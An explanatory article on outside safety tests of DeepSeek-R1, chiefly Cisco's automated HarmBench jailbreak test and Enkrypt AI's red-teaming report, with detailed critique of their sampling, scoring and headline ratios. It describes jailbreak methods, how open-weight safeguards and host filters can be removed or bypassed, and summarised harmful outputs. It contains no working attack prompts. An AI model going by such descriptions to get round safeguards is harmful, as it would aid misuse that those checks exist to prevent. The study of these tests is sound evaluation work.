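# Safety testing of DeepSeek-R1 by outside researchers and the US government

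## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and what a safety test measures

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. DeepSeek claimed that it performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, which kept o1 on its own servers, DeepSeek published R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could download, run and alter it.

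The security company Enkrypt AI (2025) cited reports that the release of DeepSeek-R1 had wiped a trillion dollars from stock markets. Within three weeks of the release, Enkrypt AI, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the AI developer Anthropic had all criticised R1 for producing harmful content too readily. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own evaluation. What each finding means depends on which model the testers questioned, whose computers it ran on, and what they counted as an answer.

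### What DeepSeek released

R1 was one of eight models DeepSeek released that day. The model card, the description that accompanies the files, lists two large models, R1-Zero and R1, each with 671 billion parameters, or weights. Of these, 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Hugging Face, the website where DeepSeek posted the files, lists R1 at 685 billion parameters. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to an extra 14-billion-parameter module that predicts several tokens at once.

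*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, from its earlier base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and an automatic check rewarded it for a correct result in the right format. The reward did not cover harmful content. R1, the model DeepSeek put on its chat website, went through more stages, including training on example conversations and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

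The other six are smaller "distilled" models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by further training existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 samples curated with R1. They carry R1's name and imitate its style of reasoning, but they are separate networks, and IBM's *DeepSeek* calls them fundamentally different from R1. Somebody who runs "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop is almost certainly running one of these. A safety test of a distilled model is therefore weak evidence about R1, since the model's tendency to refuse depends partly on the Qwen or Llama model it was built from and partly on how much of that tendency the further training preserved.

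DeepSeek (2025) released the code and models under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, and invited users in its release note to "distill & commercialize freely". The model card states that the licence allows commercial use and any modification, including using R1 to train other models. The licence does not require users to keep the model's refusals intact. For the distilled models, the card also notes the Qwen and Llama licences on the models they were based on.

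### Three ways to reach R1

Most people encountered R1 through DeepSeek's own service. They could choose it on the chat website, and Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* noted at the time that it was also available in the app. Programmers could connect their own software to DeepSeek's servers through a paid API. The release note gives prices only for the API: $0.55 per million tokens of input, or $0.14 if the servers had already stored the text, and $2.19 per million tokens of output.

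Because R1's weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines and offer it to customers. NVIDIA offers R1 as a service under its own terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model (*deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*). Google Cloud offers the May 2025 update of R1 both as a service that Google manages and as a model that customers deploy themselves (*DeepSeek R1 (0528)*).

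The third way is to download the files and run them. DeepSeek's Hugging Face repository lists the full model's weights as 8-bit numbers, one byte each, so the weights alone take up nearly 700 gigabytes. The full model therefore needs a data-centre server, which a company or university department can easily afford, rather than an ordinary home computer. The smaller distilled models need far less memory.

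The same question can get different answers along these three routes, mainly because there are two kinds of safeguard. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that the developer trains into the weights, so every copy of the model has it. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that a host runs around the model. In a revision of their paper that includes results from April 2025, Guo and colleagues describe the filter on DeepSeek's official service. It checks each user's query against a list of keywords, sends flagged conversations to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review, and retracts the answer if V3 finds a breach of the rules. On a private server without such a filter, the same answer would stay visible. DeepSeek recommends that commercial hosts add a similar filter, but the choice is theirs.

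A person who runs a copy can leave the filter out. They can also alter the weights until the model stops refusing, which is called safeguard removal. CAISI noted in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts in a test.

Every comparison between R1 and its American rivals is difficult because outsiders can reach a closed model only through its maker's service. A test of o1 therefore measures the model and OpenAI's filters together, while a test of downloaded R1 weights measures the model alone. Guo and colleagues make the same point about the rival models in their own comparisons. Comparing such results is unfair to DeepSeek if the aim is to judge how the two companies trained their models. It is fair if the aim is to judge what the public can get,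 because anyone can download R1 without filters but the public cannot get o1 without them.

Test results also depend on the model's version and settings. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it moved its API customers to the new version automatically, according to VentureBeat, so the same request to the same service could reach different weights in April and in June. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model card recommends 0.6, where answers vary from one run to the next, and advises testers to run a test several times and average the results. It also advises against using a system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places ahead of the user's text, and warns that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning unless the software forces each response to begin with it. Two careful testers who handle these differently could get different refusal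 rates from the same weights.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success

Suppose a bookseller runs a chat assistant whose maker trained it never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. If a customer asks who did it and the assistant declines to answer, that response is a refusal. If testers ask about 50 novels and the assistant declines 45 times, its refusal rate is 90%. Its compliance rate, the share of forbidden requests it answers, is 10%.

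The two figures add up to 100% only if every response is clearly either a refusal or compliance, and often a response is neither. For example, the assistant might discuss the clues, warn the customer that saying more would spoil the book, and not name the culprit. In their tests of R1, Guo and colleagues count a response as "safe" if it engages with the question and cautions the user, as a "rejection" if it refuses outright, and as "unsafe" otherwise. A tester who counts everything except an outright refusal as compliance will report a worse figure for the same behaviour. Testers must also decide whether to score R1's visible reasoning, since the model could name the culprit there and then decline to do so in its final answer. DeepSeek scored R1 both with the reasoning and without it.

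Testers also have to sort the responses, and when there are hundreds, they usually use another language model to do it. Guo and colleagues found a small judge model unreliable on one public benchmark and replaced it with a larger model.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Cisco defines as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which the testers found a jailbreak. If they extract the culprit for 40 of the 50 novels, the rate is 80%. The definition counts novels and ignores attempts, so the result depends heavily on how long the testers keep trying. If a single attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

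1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 10%, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty will succeed 88% of the time. An automated search that learns from its failures may do better. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, and it is not comparable to a compliance rate from plain requests. For example, the bookseller's assistant could decline 90% of direct questions and still reveal 80% of the endings to an attacker who keeps trying.

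A high refusal rate is also not good in itself. An assistant that refused to discuss books at all would never spoil an ending, but it would be useless to the bookseller. Some benchmarks therefore include legitimate requests too. XSTest, one of the public test sets DeepSeek used, checks whether a model refuses questions it should answer.

### From an answer to a danger

All these measures show only whether the model will answer. Whether an answer leads to harm depends on two further questions, which a test of refusals doesn't settle.

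A model that complies with a harmful request may not give an answer that is correct and detailed enough to use. The answer may be confidently wrong, or right but missing necessary details. Cisco counted an "affirmative answer" as a success, which measures willingness. To establish correctness, a tester needs an answer key or an expert. Nobody can check weapon instructions by following them, so experts have to judge them on paper. Reasoning ability matters here because a model that plans better may also plan harm better, as DeepSeek acknowledges about R1 in its own paper.

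The other question is whether the answer adds to what the person could already do. This is uplift: how much more somebody can do with the model than with the other means available. The ending of a famous detective novel is on its last pages, in any library and in a dozen online summaries, so an assistant that reveals it gives the customer almost nothing. For a novel that has been out of print for eighty years the same behaviour could be worth a great deal. In principle one measures uplift by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with everything except the model:

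uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

The result depends on who the participants are, since a specialist may gain nothing from a model that helps a beginner a lot. It depends just as much on what the second group is allowed to use. The figure will probably be smaller if that group has a search engine and other chat assistants than if it has only a textbook.

If a closed model refuses a request and no jailbreak works, it provides no uplift on that request. If it answers, the uplift may be large or nil. Refusal by an open-weight model does not rule out uplift, because a user can remove the safeguard and get the answer. R1's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is, and a high rate would have been too. Determining the danger would require comparing what the model knows and can work out with what people can find elsewhere.

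### The order of events

Fortune (2025) reported that Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania had published their test two days earlier, on a Friday, so the date was 31 January. Enkrypt AI's announcement is also dated 31 January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's claim in an interview with Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk* about competition between the United States and China. DeepSeek (2025) published a release note for the May update, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the date of the government evaluation.

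| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models |
| 31 January 2025 | Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania publish a jailbreak test of R1 |
| 31 January 2025 | Enkrypt AI announces its harmful-content test of R1 |
| 5 February 2025 | The interview with Amodei on Anthropic's evaluation appears |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1-0528, an updated R1, again with open weights |
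| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1 |

The three early tests predate R1-0528, so their results apply only to the January model. DeepSeek has since released V4, which CAISI evaluated separately, but copies of the January weights on other people's machines remain unchanged.

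## Cisco's jailbreak test

The claim that R1 failed every safety test comes from a blog post that Cisco published on 31 January 2025. The researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought the year before, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They used an automated jailbreaking program to test R1 and five American models on 50 harmful requests. R1 gave what Cisco calls an affirmative answer to all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, did so for 13.

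### HarmBench

The requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreak research by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024). They found that earlier papers on attacking language models used at least nine different set-ups, so nobody could compare results across papers. Their benchmark contains 510 tasks, or "behaviours", that most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to carry out. Cisco drew on the 400 that are text only; the other 110 involve images.

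The text behaviours fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. Two hundred are short, self-contained requests. Another 100 come with background text that the model has to use, such as a voter's profile to go with a request for personalised election misinformation. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text.

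A search engine would also answer some of these requests. One member of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets. The searcher found answers to half of those from AdvBench, an older dataset that served as a model for HarmBench's self-contained requests, and to none of the HarmBench requests with background text. Cisco did not report how many of its 50 requests were of each type, which partly determines how much R1's answers could have helped anyone.

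Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks. Code with errors counts, and so does a harmful answer with a warning attached. Vague or very short answers do not count, nor do answers that discuss the request without carrying it out. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its ability. One reader of Cisco's post asked whether R1's answers to the illegal requests were correct. HarmBench is designed not to measure correctness, except for the copyright requests, where the model has to reproduce the protected text.

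### How the team ran the test

Cisco describes the 50 requests as a uniform sample from the 400, but also says that they covered six categories. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, lists the kinds of harmful content that R1 produced, and copyright is the only HarmBench category missing from the list. A uniform sample of 50 would contain about 12 copyright requests on average, and the probability of drawing none is less than one in five million. The team probably excluded the copyright requests and sampled from the other 300. Excluding them may have raised the attack success rates, because Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low rates on copyright.

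Cisco also measured success differently from HarmBench. Suppose an attack method produces *N* inputs for one behaviour, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate for that behaviour as the average over the inputs:

ASR = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N) / *N*.

Cisco counts a behaviour as successfully attacked if any attempt works. An attack that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt scores 10% by HarmBench's definition and 100% by Cisco's. Cisco's measure reflects the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one answer, but the result is hard to interpret because Cisco did not report the number of attempts.

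Other published HarmBench scores can measure something different from Cisco's. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, uses results from a leaderboard that tests models on each request without a jailbreak, so a model could do well there and still fail Cisco's test.

The team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next token every time. Cisco calls this "the most conservative setting" and chose it to make the results easier to reproduce. Temperature does not control how strictly a model follows its safety guardrails, although ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* took the setting to mean that the models would follow theirs as strictly as possible. DeepSeek advises against using 0 for R1 and recommends 0.6, so Cisco's choice could have raised or lowered R1's score.

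Cisco scored the responses with automatic refusal detection, and people checked the jailbreaks. The human check is important because software that looks only for the wording of a refusal makes many mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues compared scoring methods with human judgements and found that a refusal detector from earlier work agreed with people about 70% of the time, while their own classifier agreed about 93% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged harmful requests many times and found an apparent success rate of 100% when checking only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Cisco did not report how many of R1's answers people read or what standard they applied.

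R1's visible reasoning also complicates the test. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which a tester cuts off a response could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. A reasoning model can easily use that many tokens before it begins its final answer. Cisco did not report its cut-off or whether the reasoning counted towards the score. It also did not say whether it queried DeepSeek's own service or a copy of the weights running elsewhere. One reader asked how many parameters the tested model had, a reasonable question because DeepSeek had released six smaller models under R1's name.

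The whole assessment cost less than $50, an average of less than 17 cents for each of the 300 combinations of six models and 50 requests. An attacker with the right software therefore needs hardly any money. The low cost also makes the small sample harder to justify, because at the same average the team could have run all 400 text behaviours against all six models for less than $400.

### Results for the six models

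Cisco presented its results in a chart. The table gives the rates, the number of requests each rate implies, and a 95% confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which 50 requests the team drew.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
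| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Press accounts disagree about how often the attack succeeded against Claude. ITPro gives a rate of 26%, the same as for o1-preview, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's category figures support 36%. It reports that the attack succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime requests to Claude and on an average of 26.24% in the other categories. In a sample of 50 requests, 87.5% most likely means 7 out of 8. About 26% of the remaining 42 is 11, which brings the total to 18, or 36%. ITPro seems to have mistakenly reported the average for the other categories as the overall rate.

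R1's rate was 100% in every category. The test spread fifty requests across six categories, or about eight per category, which is too few to rank the models on any one kind of harm. Claude's cybercrime rate, for example, is based on eight requests and has a 95% interval from 47% to almost 100%, so it may not reflect a specific weakness.

### What 50 requests can show

A perfect score on a sample doesn't establish a perfect score on the whole benchmark. If the attack worked on only 92.9% of HarmBench's requests, a random sample of 50 would still show no failures about once in 40 tries. This is where the lower end of R1's interval, rounded to 93%, comes from:

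0.929⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025.

In 100 cases split between the two models, Llama resisted the attack twice and R1 never did. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, the chance that both of these cases would fall to the same model, whichever it was, is 49%. This is also the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The result is therefore not good evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama. GPT-4o resisted seven times, and the corresponding probability is about 1%, so R1 probably was weaker than GPT-4o under this attack. For o1-preview, which resisted 37 times, the probability is less than one in a trillion.

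Several readers of Cisco's post also pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had hardly done better. The comparison with Llama is especially relevant because Meta had already published Llama's weights. Anyone who wanted a large model that was vulnerable to this attack could already download one, although R1 was stronger at reasoning.

These intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for scoring errors or the possibility that a different attack would have ranked the models differently. Cisco's later research suggests that the second problem is serious. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that the success rate of single-message attacks may be an insufficient basis for safety decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the rates for the study's 15 models ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% when the attacker sent one message and from 7.9% to 88.3%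 when the attacker could continue the conversation, and that the ranking changed.

Cisco's score of 100% and its statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" apply only to prompts that its program could alter. Cisco reported no results for the same requests without a jailbreak, but *DeepSeek-R1* includes such a comparison. DeepSeek tested the model on its own set of unsafe questions, first on their own and then combined at random with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. Without the company's filter, the share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, and the share of outright refusals fell from 5.6% to 1.9%. By DeepSeek's scoring, R1 handled most of the plain questions safely, usually by answering with caution rather than refusing.

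### Whether cheap training was the cause

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods, which it said included reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". (Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that the model writes out.) Techzine dropped the "may have" and reported the researchers as suggesting that these processes had "undermined V3's safeguards", although Cisco had not tested V3. ITPro was more careful and reported that there was no direct evidence for the link.

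Cisco compared six finished products from five companies. They differ in size, training data, budget, the amount of safety training and the filters around them, and any of these could account for a difference in score. Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require running the same attack on two versions of a model that differ only in that training.

Cisco's own results count against a simple version of its explanation. The model with the lowest attack success rate, o1-preview, is also a reasoning model, so training a model to reason does not have to leave it this vulnerable. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, and they did almost as badly as R1. Distillation, as Cisco uses the word, is how DeepSeek made the six small models after it had R1, so it could not have weakened the full-size R1. It could have affected the result if the team had tested one of the small models.

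One reader proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. This fits the 2024 HarmBench results reasonably well. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences and found that resistance to attack did not depend on size within a model family but varied greatly between families. They concluded that training data and methods mattered far more than size. If the reader is right, R1's score would reflect how much safety training DeepSeek gave it, regardless of what the rest of its training cost. Cisco's test cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that reasoning training damaged existing safeguards.

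Comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek's non-reasoning models are closer to a proper test, but their results conflict. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, while *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) measured a lower attack success rate for R1 (34.94%) than for the non-reasoning model (39.14%).

### What Cisco left out, and the follow-up

Cisco published no examples of R1's answers. One reader asked for a few harmless ones, to show less experienced people what a jailbroken response looks like, and another asked for the procedure so that others could reproduce the results. There is good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and dangerous answers, but not the list of 50 requests, since HarmBench is already public. With that list, other researchers could at least have tested the same models with the same requests.

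*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested published attacks on three models, including R1, and in some cases could not reproduce the success rates reported in the original papers.

Cisco also had a commercial interest in publicising weak models. In the post, Cisco says its team used a method similar to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco security product, and advises companies to use third-party guardrails, which it sells. Readers accused Cisco of pandering to large companies and trying to undermine a competitor. Its commercial interest is not evidence that the numbers are wrong. Cisco would benefit from high attack success rates for every model, but the same test gave o1-preview a fairly low rate.

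Another objection was that an open model has no "jail" to break. This is largely right for someone running a private copy, who can alter the weights and doesn't need a jailbreak. It is wrong about R1 as released, because DeepSeek's last stage of training included rewards for harmless answers. Jailbreaks also remain a practical problem for companies that offer R1 to customers, who can enter any prompt but cannot change the weights.

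Cisco promised a follow-up on jailbreaking reasoning models, and a research paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, soon appeared. In its round-up of threats for February 2025, Cisco described the paper as expanding on the R1 post. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. All five authors had also worked on the R1 test. The paper is about the attack method, which other researchers can examine and improve, but it does not address whether DeepSeek's training methods made R1 weaker.

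### Other security firms' tests

Other security companies reached similar conclusions in the same weeks. In *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, Tangermann reports that the AI security firm Adversa AI also found R1 very easy to jailbreak, though its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, added that every model can be broken with enough effort. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on jailbreaks of DeepSeek involving malicious tasks such as logging keystrokes, stealing data and writing targeted phishing messages. SecurityWeek listed the threat-intelligence firm KELA among teams that had jailbroken leading models, and reported that methods that had stopped working on other models long before still worked on DeepSeek's. This is probably the most damaging finding for DeepSeek, because a developer can train a model against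 attacks that are already public. SecurityWeek also covered successful jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen. A successful jailbreak shows that an attack can work on a model, but not how often it works.

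## Enkrypt AI's harmful-content test

On the day Cisco published its test, Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells safety testing and filters for AI systems, announced that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful output. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers five categories of output and compares R1 with o1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Those three models are all closed, so the comparison can't show whether R1 was worse than the open-weight models people could already download.

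### The five tests

In the harmful-output test, Enkrypt AI tried to get DeepSeek-R1 to produce hate speech and content about self-harm, sex or crime. The testers disguised their requests, and in a more advanced version of the test, the prompt changed in response to the model's answers. They succeeded 45% of the time. This figure is closer to an attack success rate than to a compliance rate, but Enkrypt AI does not state how many times each prompt was revised.

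In its insecure-code test, Enkrypt AI asked R1 to write malicious software in a range of programming languages and to reproduce known malware signatures, the patterns that antivirus programs look for. R1 did so in 78% of attempts. The test's name is misleading because programmers normally use "insecure code" to mean code with accidental security flaws. Enkrypt AI's *Risk Category Catalog* now defines it that way too, but in January 2025 the company used it for malware.

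To test for toxicity, the testers had R1 complete partial sentences related to harmful content, and 6.68% of attempts produced threats, insults, profanity or similar text. To test for bias, they prompted it to link qualities, professions and other attributes with groups defined by religion, race, gender or health, and counted 83% of attempts as successful. The success rate for CBRN content was 13%.

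Enkrypt AI's report did not explain how the company decided which answers counted as harmful. *Automated Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025), a company blog post from the following month, describes its usual process: one AI system writes the attacks and another assesses the responses. The company probably tested R1 the same way, but it did not report how often the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers. It also did not state the temperature setting or whether it queried DeepSeek's own service or a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

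The text of the report also gives no sample sizes. If the toxicity figure of 6.68% is a simple share of attacks, that test used at least 374 prompts, because no smaller number can produce a rate that rounds to 6.68%. The other four rates are whole percentages, which almost any number of prompts could produce.

### What "11 times" means

The headline figures are relative rates, which divide R1's rate by another model's:

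relative rate = R1's rate ÷ the other model's rate.

The absolute difference is one model's rate of harmful answers minus the other's. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models. If the first answers 40 (4%) and the second 440 (44%), the second is 11 times as likely to answer and gives 400 more harmful answers. If the first answers 1 (0.1%) and the second 11 (1.1%), the ratio is still 11, but the second gives only 10 more.

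Enkrypt AI published percentages for R1, but its text gives almost only ratios for the other models. The approximate rates in this table are R1's rate divided by each ratio.

| Category | R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 45% | 4% (ratio 11) | 18% (2.5) | 7.5% (6) |
| Insecure code | 78% | 17% (4.5) | 62% (1.25) | 31% (2.5) |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.7% (2.5) | 1.5% (4.5) | about 0% |
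| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | similar to R1 | 28% (3) |
| CBRN content | 13% | 3.7% (3.5) | 6.5% (2) | 3.7% (3.5) |

The actual "11 times" increase is therefore close to the first example, a rise from about 4% to 45%. The gap between R1 and o1 on harmful output was also large in absolute terms.

Other headlines are harder to interpret without the percentages. Enkrypt AI announced that R1 was 4 times more toxic than GPT-4o and 4 times more vulnerable to generating insecure code than o1 (4.5 times for both in the detailed results). The gap was about 5 percentage points for toxicity and about 61 for insecure code. The "11 times" figure corresponds to a gap of 41 points, which is smaller than both the insecure-code gap and the 55-point gap for "3 times more biased".

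A ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. R1 resisted 55% of the harmful-output attacks and o1 resisted about 96%, so the same results could be reported as o1 being 1.7 times as resistant as R1. The ratio can't be large when the comparison model already fails often. GPT-4o produced malware in roughly 62% of attempts, so even a model that always complied would have produced it only 1.6 times as often.

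Ratios with a small denominator are also unstable. If Enkrypt AI had sent each model 100 harmful-output prompts, and 45 had succeeded against R1 and 4 against o1, the ratio would be about 11, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to about 30. Chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the difference between the models, but the ratio would be a very imprecise estimate of its size.

### A different comparator for each headline

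Enkrypt AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with o1 on harmful output and insecure code, GPT-4o on toxicity, Claude 3 Opus on bias, and both o1 and Claude 3 Opus on CBRN content. In every category, this choice gives the largest meaningful ratio available. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4o on toxicity, but its rate was too close to zero to give a meaningful ratio. Enkrypt AI did not explain the choice.

If Enkrypt AI had compared R1 with GPT-4o in every category, the ratios would have been 2.5 for harmful output, 1.25 for insecure code, 4.5 for toxicity, 2 for CBRN content and about 1 for bias. R1 would still have looked worse in four categories, but by much smaller margins. The bias headline is the most misleading of the five because the report describes R1's bias as similar to that of GPT-4o and o1. Enkrypt AI left that similarity out of its press release.

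The results look milder on Enkrypt AI's own summary measure. Its *Safety Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models, averages the success rates in the five categories into a risk score. By that formula R1 scores about 45. If "similar" bias means that o1's rate was also about 83%, o1 scores about 22, roughly half as much. Bias accounts for more than a third of R1's score and CBRN content for about 6%, because the average gives a biased hiring recommendation the same weight as an answer about chemical weapons.

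In its press release, Enkrypt AI also wrote that R1 ranked in the "bottom 20th percentile for AI safety". The report gives that ranking only for toxicity, on a leaderboard of more than 100 models. In a blog post published the same day about a safety-tuned model, Enkrypt AI ranked "DeepSeek R1" 69th overall, which would leave at least 30 models below it. It is unclear whether that rank is for the full R1 or for the distilled model that the company had tuned.

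Some press coverage exaggerated the claims further. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* turned a comparison with one model in one category into a general claim about danger. It also reported that 45% of all tests got past R1's safeguards, although that figure covers only harmful output. The Euronews article *'Harmful and toxic output'* (Davies, 2025) correctly named o1 as the model R1 was compared with. Euronews asked DeepSeek for comment but had received no reply when it published.

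### What the published examples show

Enkrypt AI printed one prompt and response for each category, which is more than Cisco printed. Several of these examples are weak evidence, even though Enkrypt AI presumably chose ones that illustrated its findings well.

The example of harmful output is an article about how terrorist groups persuade recruits. R1 presented it as a guide to understanding and countering those tactics, and the printed text describes recruiters' methods without addressing potential recruits. Enkrypt AI's press release said that R1 had "drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations", and Euronews repeated the claim. If the company meant this article, the description is wrong. The article would also not count as a success under HarmBench's rules.

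To check for bias, the testers asked R1 to invent profiles of two job applicants, who differed only in their names, and to match one to a senior post and the other to a menial one. R1 gave the applicant with the English-sounding name a business degree and the senior post, and the applicant with the Spanish-sounding name a high-school diploma and the menial job. Because the prompt required one applicant to get the worse job, a model choosing at random would produce the same stereotype half the time. To measure bias, a tester has to repeat the task many times with different names and compare the result with that 50% baseline. Enkrypt AI reported no baseline for its figure of 83%.

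The insecure-code example is a request for a kind of program that was common and legitimate on 1980s personal computers. R1 wrote it for those machines, although the request specified a modern type of processor. The printed answer contains a stray sentence introducing a reformatted version of "your text", which suggests that somebody passed it through a chat assistant before publication. In its press release, Enkrypt AI described this category as the ability to generate "functional hacking tools", but the report does not mention anyone running the code.

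### The CBRN questions

Enkrypt AI defined its CBRN test as an attempt to obtain graduate-level content about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It did not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity is not normally part of CBRN. Because the company reported a single rate for the whole test, the 13% may include many answers about computer attacks and few about chemical or biological weapons.

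Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) gives no indication that experts checked the answers or that the testers had an answer key. In the web version, a table based on NIST's list of generative AI risks marks confabulation (a model's tendency to state false things confidently) as "Not Tested". The same table rates R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured. The 13% therefore shows how often R1 supplied content that looked relevant, and some of that content could have been wrong.

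In the published example, R1 explained how mustard gas interacts with DNA, and Enkrypt AI called the explanation "a clear biosecurity threat". But Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* pointed out that scientists have studied these interactions for years. Explaining how a poison damages cells is a standard part of toxicology and does not tell anyone how to make or use it. The question would probably not fit Enkrypt AI's current definition of CBRN content, which covers production, weaponisation and acquisition.

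A later study by Enkrypt AI's researchers, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), was much more transparent. The team wrote 200 prompts, 50 for each of the four CBRN domains, and tested ten models, though not R1. Two raters classified every answer as safe or unsafe. Their agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the team settled the remaining disagreements by arbitration. The raters judged only safety, so this study did not establish whether the answers were correct either.

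Absolute success rates also depend heavily on the test. The median across the ten models was 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% for the strongest jailbreak. Even the lower figure is more than twice R1's 13%, but the prompts and scoring were different, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was safer than those models.

Enkrypt AI's malware figures have a similar problem. VentureBeat's *Looking for reliable AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo produced malware in 21.78% of Enkrypt AI's tests in May 2024. The R1 report implies a figure of about 62% for GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. Either the newer model was far worse or the test had changed, so Enkrypt AI's percentages are safe to compare only within a single round of testing.

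### Commercial interest and narrow uses

Enkrypt AI had a direct commercial interest in the findings. It recommended that anyone using R1 add safety training, continuous red teaming, guardrails (filters on the model's inputs and outputs) and monitoring, and it sells products or services for all of these. Its blog version of the press release, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), now ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

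This is a good reason to distrust Enkrypt AI's choice of headlines but a weaker reason to distrust its measurements, since the company also published results that weaken its case against R1, such as the similar bias of GPT-4o and o1. Cisco's test found R1 easier to attack than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o easier to attack than an early version of o1. Enkrypt AI found the same order for harmful output, insecure code and CBRN content, which makes the ranking more credible than any of the ratios.

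Enkrypt AI's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, said that R1 "may be viable for narrowly scoped applications" if the operator adds guardrails and continuous monitoring. This is a reasonable position for businesses, because a company that uses R1 only to sort invoices can block all other requests, so it matters much less whether the model would write malware when asked. The advice doesn't address people who download the weights to misuse them.

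## Anthropic's biological-weapons evaluation

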